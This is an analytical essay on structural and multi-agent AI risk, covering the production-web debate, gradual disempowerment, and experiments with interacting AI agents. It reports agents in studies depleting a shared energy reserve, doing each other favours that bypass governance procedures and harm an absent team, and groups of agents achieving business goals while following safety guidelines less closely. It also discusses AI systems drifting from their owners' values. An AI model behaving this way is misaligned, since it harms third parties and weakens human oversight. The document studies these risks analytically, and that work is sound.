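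7. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, some banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers. Governments demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules until stricter countries give in or lose influence. In a fourth, trading programs build a similar economy within about two years. All four end in human extinction. Critch concludes that the pressure to produce explains the result better than the choices of any one firm.

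These variations clarify the concept, but one author chose all four endings, so they are not evidence that a real economy would be so hard to divert. The first two steps resemble the way firms have adopted many earlier technologies. The fifth and sixth require much more, since regulators in every major country must fall behind and never catch up. One commenter on the post pointed out that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. In practice, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes resist change.

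### Selection by speed

Competition can change an economy even if no firm changes its behaviour, because some firms grow faster than others. Suppose that careful firms test every AI system before they use it and grow 5% a cycle, where a cycle is one round of investing, selling and reinvesting. Careless firms skip the tests and grow 7%. If careful firms start with nine tenths of the market, their share after *n* cycles is

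0.9 × 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.9 × 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.1 × 1.07<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Cycles | Careful firms' share | Time if a cycle is a year | Time if a cycle is a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 78% | 50 years | 1 year |
| 116 | 50% | 116 years | 2.2 years |
| 233 | 10% | 233 years | 4.5 years |

Yearly cycles would give several generations of politicians time to notice the trend, but with weekly cycles, careful firms could lose most of the market before a legislature had passed a law.

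Faster decisions speed up selection only where they also speed up growth. In the weekly version, the shares depend only on the ratio of the two growth factors, 1.07/1.05, or about 1.019, so they would change just as fast if careful firms stayed the same size and careless ones grew 1.9% a week. A careless firm growing 7% a week would become 34 times as large in a year, which looks implausible, but at 1.9% it would become only 2.7 times as large. Some young software companies grow that fast. A construction company could not, even if its AI planned each project in an hour, because it would still have to wait for the concrete to set.

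The example leaves out regulation, buyers who value care, and accidents that ruin careless firms, any of which could reverse the result. Careless firms would lose their whole advantage if a regulatory charge took 1.9% of their size each cycle, or if accidents destroyed 1.9% of them by value each cycle. If buyers paid enough extra for tested products to raise the careful firms' growth to 7%, careful firms would keep their nine-tenths share.

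However, some of these checks do not speed up when the cycles do. Suppose accidents ruin a tenth of the careless firms every year. With yearly cycles, these losses more than cancel the careless firms' advantage, but with weekly cycles only about 0.2% of them fail per cycle, and the group keeps most of its lead. Accidents also have little effect on careless firms' growth if other people bear the damage.

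The example also assumes that the careless firms' lead never shrinks. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the harder an AI system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people and other systems adapt, until the patterns no longer hold. A lead that rests on such patterns could disappear without any regulation. But by the same argument, the economy would also become less stable, because every participant keeps adjusting to the others.

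### Why would an aligned firm harm its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the production web in the comments under Critch's post. He asked why any firm would aim to maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, join the network and produce efficiently, but would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. In his view, competition explains why firms invest so much but not what happens to the wealth.

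Christiano found the ending especially puzzling because the machines in the story still get electricity and new factories. He argued that an aligned AI system should put just as much effort into securing food and oxygen if they ran short, and that an aligned AI chief executive that saw the danger coming would explain it to the board. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned.

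Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small flaws add up. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If an AI chief executive makes a million decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the company, it will almost certainly ruin the company. But the calculation is much less alarming if the board can notice and correct most mistakes.

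He then described how boards might give up that ability. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards would prefer that every company kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Critch sees this mainly as a failure of bargaining between companies.

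Christiano considers a system that keeps its owners satisfied for now while drifting away from what they really want a central example of misalignment. He also thought that acting on human values would be too small a competitive disadvantage to matter. Suppose one person saves 95% of their income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

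Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but expected the advantage of ignoring human values to be larger during the transition to advanced AI. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares only about efficient business. The group makes its culture more productive, the other culture copies it to keep up, and such groups eventually dominate both. He suggested that these groups would also cooperate with each other more easily because they share a simple aim.

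Christiano asked why this group would do better than people who cared about human welfare and still invested most of their money. He also doubted that it would cooperate so well across borders. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should select against it. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this does not show why businesses would be better at such deals than their home countries.

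Both made concessions. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the firms in his story, and said that better alignment and better cooperation would complement each other. He was urging new researchers to consider cooperation, not asking Christiano to leave alignment. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. He also expected people to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not make AI safe enough. This last point makes parts of the production web more plausible, although Christiano still attributes the danger to misalignment.

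Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that governments would step in. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He therefore thought that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn them that they would die otherwise. Critch was less confident. His personal judgement was that there was at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system.

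### What the disagreement depends on

The answer depends partly on whose interests an aligned system serves. Christiano's objection is strongest when the harm also falls on the owners, as it would if everyone died, and much weaker when it falls on people who own nothing. A factory's AI manager can be perfectly aligned with distant shareholders and still poison a river. Another commenter noted that even shareholders are not fully safe, because a company can raise its share price by polluting the places where they live.

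How much care slows a firm's growth matters just as much. In the selection example, careful firms grow two percentage points more slowly and lose half the market after 116 cycles. If testing slowed them by only 0.2 points, so that they grew 6.8% instead of 7%, losing half the market would take about 1,170 cycles. At one cycle a week, that is more than 22 years, long enough for most governments to react. Christiano's estimate implies a slowdown closer to 0.2 points than to two, but neither he nor Critch had data from real companies.

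Finally, companies and countries must be able to reach an agreement before the damage becomes permanent. This is easy in the workshop example but harder with thousands of firms in many countries, each of which could gain by quietly breaking the agreement. However, AI could also make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor.

The premise therefore holds for ordinary harms such as pollution, which persist even when each AI system is well aligned with its owner. It holds for human extinction only if many of the AI systems are misaligned after all, or if bargaining fails even though nearly everyone would gain from a deal and can learn of the danger in time.

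### A shared battery

Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do when they share a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households that had surplus solar power by day and needed electricity at night. An AI agent managed each household, and all four drew on one energy reserve. The agents could also switch off some appliances or contribute part of their surplus. Each agent was instructed to keep its own household supplied throughout the run. The agents were warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but were not asked to preserve it or cooperate. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken before.

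The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refills at a rate that depends on how full it is:

refill = *r* × level × (1 − level / capacity).

The reserve refills fastest when half full, so overuse slows its recovery. With *r* at 0.611, it gains 9.17 kWh a round at a level of 30 but only about 5.1 at a level of 10.

After using their own surplus, the households still needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The researchers varied only the reserve's refill rate. Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. They did 180 runs, including extra checks, and measured how far below half full the reserve was on average. For comparison, they calculated what purely selfish households would do if they cared a lot about later rounds and if they cared somewhat less.

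| Fastest possible refill per round | Average shortfall with AI agents | Patient selfish households | Less patient selfish households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | Almost 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13–36% | 0% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39–58% | 0% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, so the instructions alone did not cause the overuse. At the slowest refill rate, the agents asked for about 21% more during the first half of the run than the reserve could replace even at its fastest. Its average level fell below half within five to seven rounds, and the households later needed more backup power from the grid.

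Very little restraint would have been enough. At the slowest rate, the gap between need and refill was 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh for each household. Ignoring wear on the battery, the households could have closed the gap if each had used just under 5% less than its nightly demand of 10 kWh.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a system-level alignment failure that tests of isolated responses would miss. They are right about the tests, but the result is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than it appears. In the calculation, patient households kept the reserve healthy even though each cared only about itself. The AI agents behaved more like the less patient households, who value supply 20 rounds ahead about a third as much as the patient ones do. So they were also bad at their own task of keeping the power on for the whole run. Agents that planned ahead better might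 have avoided the problem without any new rules.

More capable agents may not be enough, however. The paper cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and others in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource.

### When users copy whoever earns most

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the selection example in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for simple games and then turn each strategy into code. Half of the strategies were meant to serve the group and half the individual player. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game, which made 9,216 across the three models.

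In one of the games, each player has one unit of money and can keep it or put it into a common fund. The fund doubles the money and divides it equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each gets two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. But a player who contributes gets back only half of their own unit in a group of four, and only about 3% of it in a group of 64. Players in a larger group therefore have more reason to keep their money, even though each would gain just as much if everyone contributed.

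To study selection, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant. After several games, each user compared results with a random other user and sometimes copied that user's choices. Selection was mild, since their settings gave a user a 50% chance of copying someone who had earned the same amount and a 73% chance of copying someone with the greatest possible lead. Selfish assistants still came to dominate in the larger groups, and the users together earned much less than they could have.

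This experiment supports the fourth premise better than the shared battery does, because the selfish assistants did what their users had asked. Every user had a good reason to copy a more successful neighbour, and the copying made the group poorer. The selfishness came from the users' instructions, though, so the experiment does not show that assistants become selfish by themselves. The players also had no way to negotiate, build a reputation or punish anyone directly. The paper describes its analysis as "structural rather than predictive", meaning that it shows where such copying leads, not how quickly a real population would get there.

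### Agents that work together too well

AI agents can create harmful externalities by cooperating as well as by competing. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with separate tasks often did each other favours without any incentive to. Each action was permitted, but together they bypassed the procedure meant to govern the work, and some favours harmed a team that was not present. Telling agents to stay within their own tasks reduced the problem more than telling them where to redirect requests. Penalties for harm and feedback about the consequences also helped.

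*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents that had assigned roles and a common goal. On 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with safety guidelines, the groups achieved better business results but followed the guidelines less closely. The agents in a group did not catch each other's lapses reliably enough to prevent this. If this pattern holds in real companies, competition would favour the less safe arrangement, much as it favours the careless firms in the selection example. But the researchers chose tasks that would bring out this conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how often the conflict arises in ordinary work.

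### From games to economies

Real economies have many protections that most of these experiments leave out. Companies sign contracts, remember who cheated them and take disputes to court. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can preserve shared fisheries and pastures by monitoring use and punishing repeat offenders more severely. The battery experiment removed all such measures on purpose, so its results probably overstate how badly a well-governed market would do. The results are more relevant to new settings without established rules, such as anonymous AI assistants that share a web service.

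Most of the agents also ran on small, cheap models, and the stakes were imaginary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents in many tests could reason about their own interests but failed to coordinate well enough to benefit from it. More capable agents might make better agreements, or they might be better at exploiting one another, and we cannot learn which from experiments with weak agents. According to the survey, good results in a test of social reasoning also do not establish human-level social reasoning. Cooperation in a simple game is therefore not good evidence that the same agents would cooperate in business.

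None of these studies tests the central dispute between Critch and Christiano, because none combines well-aligned agents, a harmful shared problem, strong competitive pressure and a realistic chance to negotiate. An experiment could compare groups that differ only in whether their agents can make binding agreements. If agreements reliably prevented the harm even in large groups, Christiano's and Shulman's optimism would have much better support. If agents kept failing to agree, or made deals that harmed people outside the group, there would be experimental evidence for Critch's worry, which now rests mainly on stories.

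## Whether human control over these systems would weaken

The third premise is that AI would give markets and similar systems more numerous, faster and more responsive users, while human control over the systems would not keep up. The effect of these users would be much less worrying if human control did keep up, because people can live with a powerful street or market if they can still change it.

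*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues in detail that human control would weaken gradually rather than through a sudden takeover. In its account, firms, governments and individuals each find it useful to let AI do things that people used to do. Human influence shrinks as these choices add up, even if no AI system seeks power.

### Why societies have served their people so far

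The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
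4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at around 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because café owners want customers who have earned money to spend. If machines did all this work, people would no longer have wages to spend, and businesses would have less reason to cater to them.

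Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year from workers. If a tenth of them stop working in protest, it loses $10 billion. If AI companies paid $95 billion of the total and workers only $5 billion, the same protest would cost it $0.5 billion. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and they sometimes refuse orders, a limit that automated forces could remove.

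Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear when the community failed. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep spreading a harmful belief even if no people held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney, and users posted the conversations online. The posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of instruction could then make models from other companies behave similarly.

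The loss of human control could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

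### How the losses could spread and last

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion influences governments, so the healthier systems might correct the others. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through these connections just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

Restoring human control over one system can also weaken it over another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government controls AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear. More direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but it would also give whatever shapes their opinions more influence over the state.

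A loss of human control could be hard to reverse because it would weaken the usual ways of regaining it. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work by withdrawing something that a company or government needs. If AI can supply the labour, revenue and soldiers, people have nothing essential left to withdraw. Better surveillance could also stop protests before they grow. A country that brought people back into important roles might fall behind one that did not. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible".

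This is the least certain step. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either. People depend on electricity, for instance, and still regulate the companies that supply it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why restoring influence could be difficult, but these do not show that it would be impossible. They think people can still intervene.

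### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent because people who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are high and the state pays for schools and hospitals, though citizens lack a say in government. Kuwait, by contrast, combined oil wealth with the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf for decades. In May 2024 the emir dissolved that parliament and suspended parts of the constitution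 for up to four years, but citizens kept their public jobs and free health care.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil itself causes such outcomes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for the ideas that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy and that oil governments spend more on internal security.

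But the Gulf monarchies might have been undemocratic even without oil. To try to rule this out, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, in a 2011 study. They found no general tendency for a country to become more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government receives the money, as the argument about AI revenue implies.

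Oil can also help democracy. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that oil helped democracy in Venezuela for several decades, because the government could use oil money to help the poor without heavily taxing the rich, which gave the rich less reason to support a coup. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. It still taxes its citizens heavily and saves much of the oil money in a public fund.

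Studies within a single country can better isolate the effect of taxes. In an experiment with nearly 1,900 people in an Indonesian district, Laura Paler presented the local budget to some as tax money and to others as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and take political action. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that additional local tax revenue improved public services more than the same amount of oil royalties did. Both results support the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, but on a small scale.

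These studies suggest that it is dangerous for a government not to need its citizens' taxes, but that strong institutions can survive this. They are only a partial test of what advanced AI might do, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and technicians.

The link between dependence and good treatment is also weaker than the second claim suggests. Kulveit and colleagues describe public education as a response to the state's need for its citizens, and cite research by Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues that states often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience, so a state that needs people may control them instead of giving them a say.

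### Keeping votes and property without doing the work

The most direct reply is that people can keep authority over a system without working in it. Retired people do little paid work and do not serve in the army, but they vote in large numbers and governments spend a lot on them. In Qatar, foreigners make up about 90% of the population and do most of the work, while citizens keep the wealth and the legal privileges.

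Neither example closely matches a world in which AI systems do almost all the work, including administration and defence. Today's workers have their own reasons to protect pensions because they expect to retire one day, but AI systems would have no such expectation. Qatar can expel its foreign workers, and they do not run its government.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reply to income. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who would still be people and could let capable AI invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. Competition would not obviously push anyone to let AI own property, since a person can let an AI run a business without interference and still keep the profits.

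Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Suppose landowners hold half of a country's wealth. If land gains 1% a year and industry 5%, their share falls to about 13% in 50 years, although their land is worth nearly two thirds more. But landowners who bought shares in industry could keep up. So people with investments might be fairly safe, while those who have only their labor would not.

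Property rights also depend on someone enforcing them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, told the interviewer Wiblin that it isn't clear people would keep their property in practice once machines ran the economy. He added that they would not necessarily lose it, since keeping people alive might be very cheap, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to keep theirs. Like Carl Shulman in the debate over the production web, it expects that honest AI advisers would warn these few dozen leaders in time for them to agree to stop. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI,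 but describes the essay as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It offers much less reassurance to average citizens, who would have no more say under a dozen executives than under an automated economy. The objection also assumes that leaders direct their institutions. Defenders of the paper reply that chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their institutions require, and that those who refuse may not stay in office for long.

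The essay also argues that people can hand over decisions without losing control. A person who hires a good lawyer has more control over a legal dispute, even if the lawyer makes most of the decisions. Aligned AI could increase people's control in the same way. But the client can dismiss the lawyer, and usually knows whether the case was won. People would likewise need to be able to dismiss an AI, and to judge its work without relying on that same AI.

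### Institutions that already follow their mandates

Some critics point out that large institutions are already much more capable than any individual and still do roughly what they are told. The US Federal Reserve has a legal mandate to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. It sometimes fails, as when consumer prices rose about 9% in the year to June 2022. But it raised interest rates sharply, inflation fell to about 3% within a year, and it never tried to escape its mandate. Many safety researchers would be very pleased if an AI system with the same powers behaved as well.

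The comparison is encouraging, but the Federal Reserve is staffed by people, who can resign, testify to Congress or tell a journalist if their superiors break the law. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect a good record from an institution that still relies on people, so we cannot infer from it what would happen if AI replaced most of the staff.

Replacing human officials with AI could improve control in some ways. Designers could make a thousand copies of an AI system and test each in a different crisis, which nobody can do with a central bank. They could also train AI officials to refuse illegal orders, but the people who choose these systems may not want that. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI officials partly because they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. An AI official that always obeyed its minister would be aligned with the minister, but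 citizens would lose the protection they now get from human officials who can refuse orders.

A related reply is that institutions tend to be weak when they oppose an interest shared by everyone they depend on. For example, when the British government introduced a poll tax in England in 1990, millions of people refused to pay, and a new government soon replaced the tax. Refusing worked because the government needed their money. If it had depended on AI companies for revenue, refusal would have hurt it less, so this protection could weaken just when people needed it.

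Institutions might still depend on people legally after they stop depending on them in practice. A company's board answers to shareholders because the law requires it, even if no shareholder has ever worked there. As long as courts and police enforce such rules, shareholders and voters can replace those who run an institution. People's control over other institutions would then depend largely on who controls the courts and police, and the arguments about automated states apply most strongly to those two.

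### Whether people would notice and agree to act

A slow loss of control would give people time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have more capable AI to help solve it. It therefore recommends leaving most of the work until later and concentrating now on sudden dangers, such as a coup carried out with AI.

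Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changing attitudes. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to take away their influence could organise long before it does.

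Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but think AI would weaken it. Jedlička is right that this needs more evidence than they provide. He doesn't predict a smooth correction, though, because he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. Resistance may also come too late if people are content. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to give the strongest version of the view it criticises, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. In this scenario, the minority who want honest AI can still get it, but others treat their warnings as an attack.

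AI could weaken people's influence, but it could also help them make collective decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasts, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and tools for bargaining. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a test of one such tool with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their views on a political question. A language model drafted a statement it predicted the group would support, then revised it after members criticised the draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

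That is a useful result, but the groups had little at stake. A tool that helps five strangers find common ground may not help a union and a company divide the profits. Both sides in a negotiation can also use AI, and the richer side may have a better system. If most citizens relied on the same model for advice, its errors would not cancel out, for the same reason as in Kohli's simulated market.

AI could help regulators monitor these systems, since it might be able to read every contract in an industry, which a regulator with a few hundred staff cannot do. People also don't have to react at machine speed if they write the rules in advance, as the automatic trading halt in 2010 showed. Both approaches require the regulator to have access to the records and the authority to act on them, which better AI does not provide by itself.

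### How much time slow adoption would give

People would have more time to respond if AI spreads slowly through society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it will spread slowly even if the technology improves quickly. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

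They also report that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. This figure supports their case less than it seems to, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically. The product change removed the barrier without requiring users to learn anything.

Speed matters because political responses can take years. New York's congestion charge started almost six years after it was approved. If people made all the decisions in an industry and their share then fell by a tenth each year, they would still make about 53% of them after six years. If their share halved each year, they would make less than 2%. A law protecting human oversight could take effect in the first case while many companies still had experienced staff to do the overseeing, but in the second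 it would require skills that most companies had already lost.

But slow adoption does not change where society is heading. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so their argument allows for a longer timetable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption can be slow, particularly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's effects. The obstacles that delay adoption can also delay repairs. An agency that takes decades to install a computer system may take just as long to remove one that works badly.

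A system can also change long before most of its users adopt AI. In the Pasadena traffic model, routes were equally fast once about 17% of drivers used an app. Slow adoption gives the least protection against deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They recommend better defences across society but admit that the US government is not good at the ordinary policymaking this requires. In a footnote to their 2025 essay, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

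### How much human participation has fallen

So far, there is limited evidence that AI is reducing labour's share of income. The US share was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. This Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers only businesses outside farming, and is a narrower measure than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The share has been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

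Surveys of US workers suggest that the share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from about 4% in late 2024 to nearly 6% in August 2025. These figures are workers' own estimates. Because they count hours in which a person was still working, they measure how much people use AI, not how many decisions they have handed over to it.

Broader figures also show little displacement. In mid-2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson as observing that US economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But national averages can hide losses in particular groups, such as people looking for their first job. They also wouldn't show when a manager keeps their job and salary but approves whatever an AI system recommends.

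*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for a loss of human influence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. It searched for signs that a conversation could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users rated such conversations more highly than others. The higher ratings suggest that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are keeping control.

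The study links these cases to the larger argument by considering teams of people and AI, which may compete with people working alone before fully autonomous AI does. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while a person still appears to be in charge. The conversations came from one company's consumer chatbot, so they cannot show whether this is happening in companies or governments.

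Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would come closer to tracking human control, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Neither would be enough alone. One board might let AI make nearly every decision and still be able to replace it within a day, while another might formally approve every decision without understanding any of them. A better test would be how often people overrule the AI, whether the organisation follows their decision when they do, and whether it can keep working without the AI.

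## What safety work would have to cover

If the four premises hold, safety work must also cover the systems through which agents affect one another. This could mean watching for more causes of harm, testing and designing more kinds of things, or involving more kinds of people and authorities. A reader can accept one of these without the others.

Suppose 100,000 homes have AI agents, made by several companies, that charge the family car when electricity is cheapest. Each charger draws 7 kilowatts, and the cheap rate starts at midnight. If every agent does what its household wants and starts charging at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized gas power station.

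The companies could add such surges to the list of harms they look for. They could also test thousands of agents together under the same electricity tariff, or propose a tariff whose cheap rate starts at different times on different streets. That would mean testing and designing a pricing rule as well as an AI system. But only the electricity supplier can change its tariff, and only a regulator can make all suppliers do so, so fixing the problem would also take grid engineers and energy officials.

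### The narrower plan

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm to humanity has a narrower scope. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), groups dangers by their source, because harms with similar sources tend to need similar remedies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task that people can.

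| Risk area | What happens | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | An AI that runs a power grid overloads a line in need of maintenance | No |
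| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it | The midnight surge | No |

The plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because this category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create.

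Shah and colleagues' plan already recognises the additional causes of harm. It sets structural risks aside because of who is able to deal with them, not because of how dangerous they are. If anything, that supports involving more authorities. Shah and colleagues also expect some of their technical work to help, because if developers can train a model to meet almost any standard, regulators can require standards that are hard to state precisely.

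Whether a risk counts as structural can depend on who supplies the agents. If one company made all 100,000 charging agents, it could prevent the surge by adding a random delay to its software. If ten companies made them, each could remove only part of the surge, and customers of a company that added a delay might pay slightly more than its rivals' customers.

### Safeguarded markets for agents

Later in 2025, another group at Google DeepMind addressed part of what the plan had left out. Séb Krier worked on both papers, which suggests they are complementary rather than rival views. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that can do together what none can do alone. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the report. If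 such a network became good at enough kinds of work, it would amount to AGI, even though no developer had built or tested it as a single system.

One proposal has four layers: rules for the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose links to the internet, banks and infrastructure all pass through controlled gates. Every agent would have a digital identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. If trading sped up abnormally, automatic circuit breakers could slow the fastest agents or, in serious cases, pause all non-essential activity.

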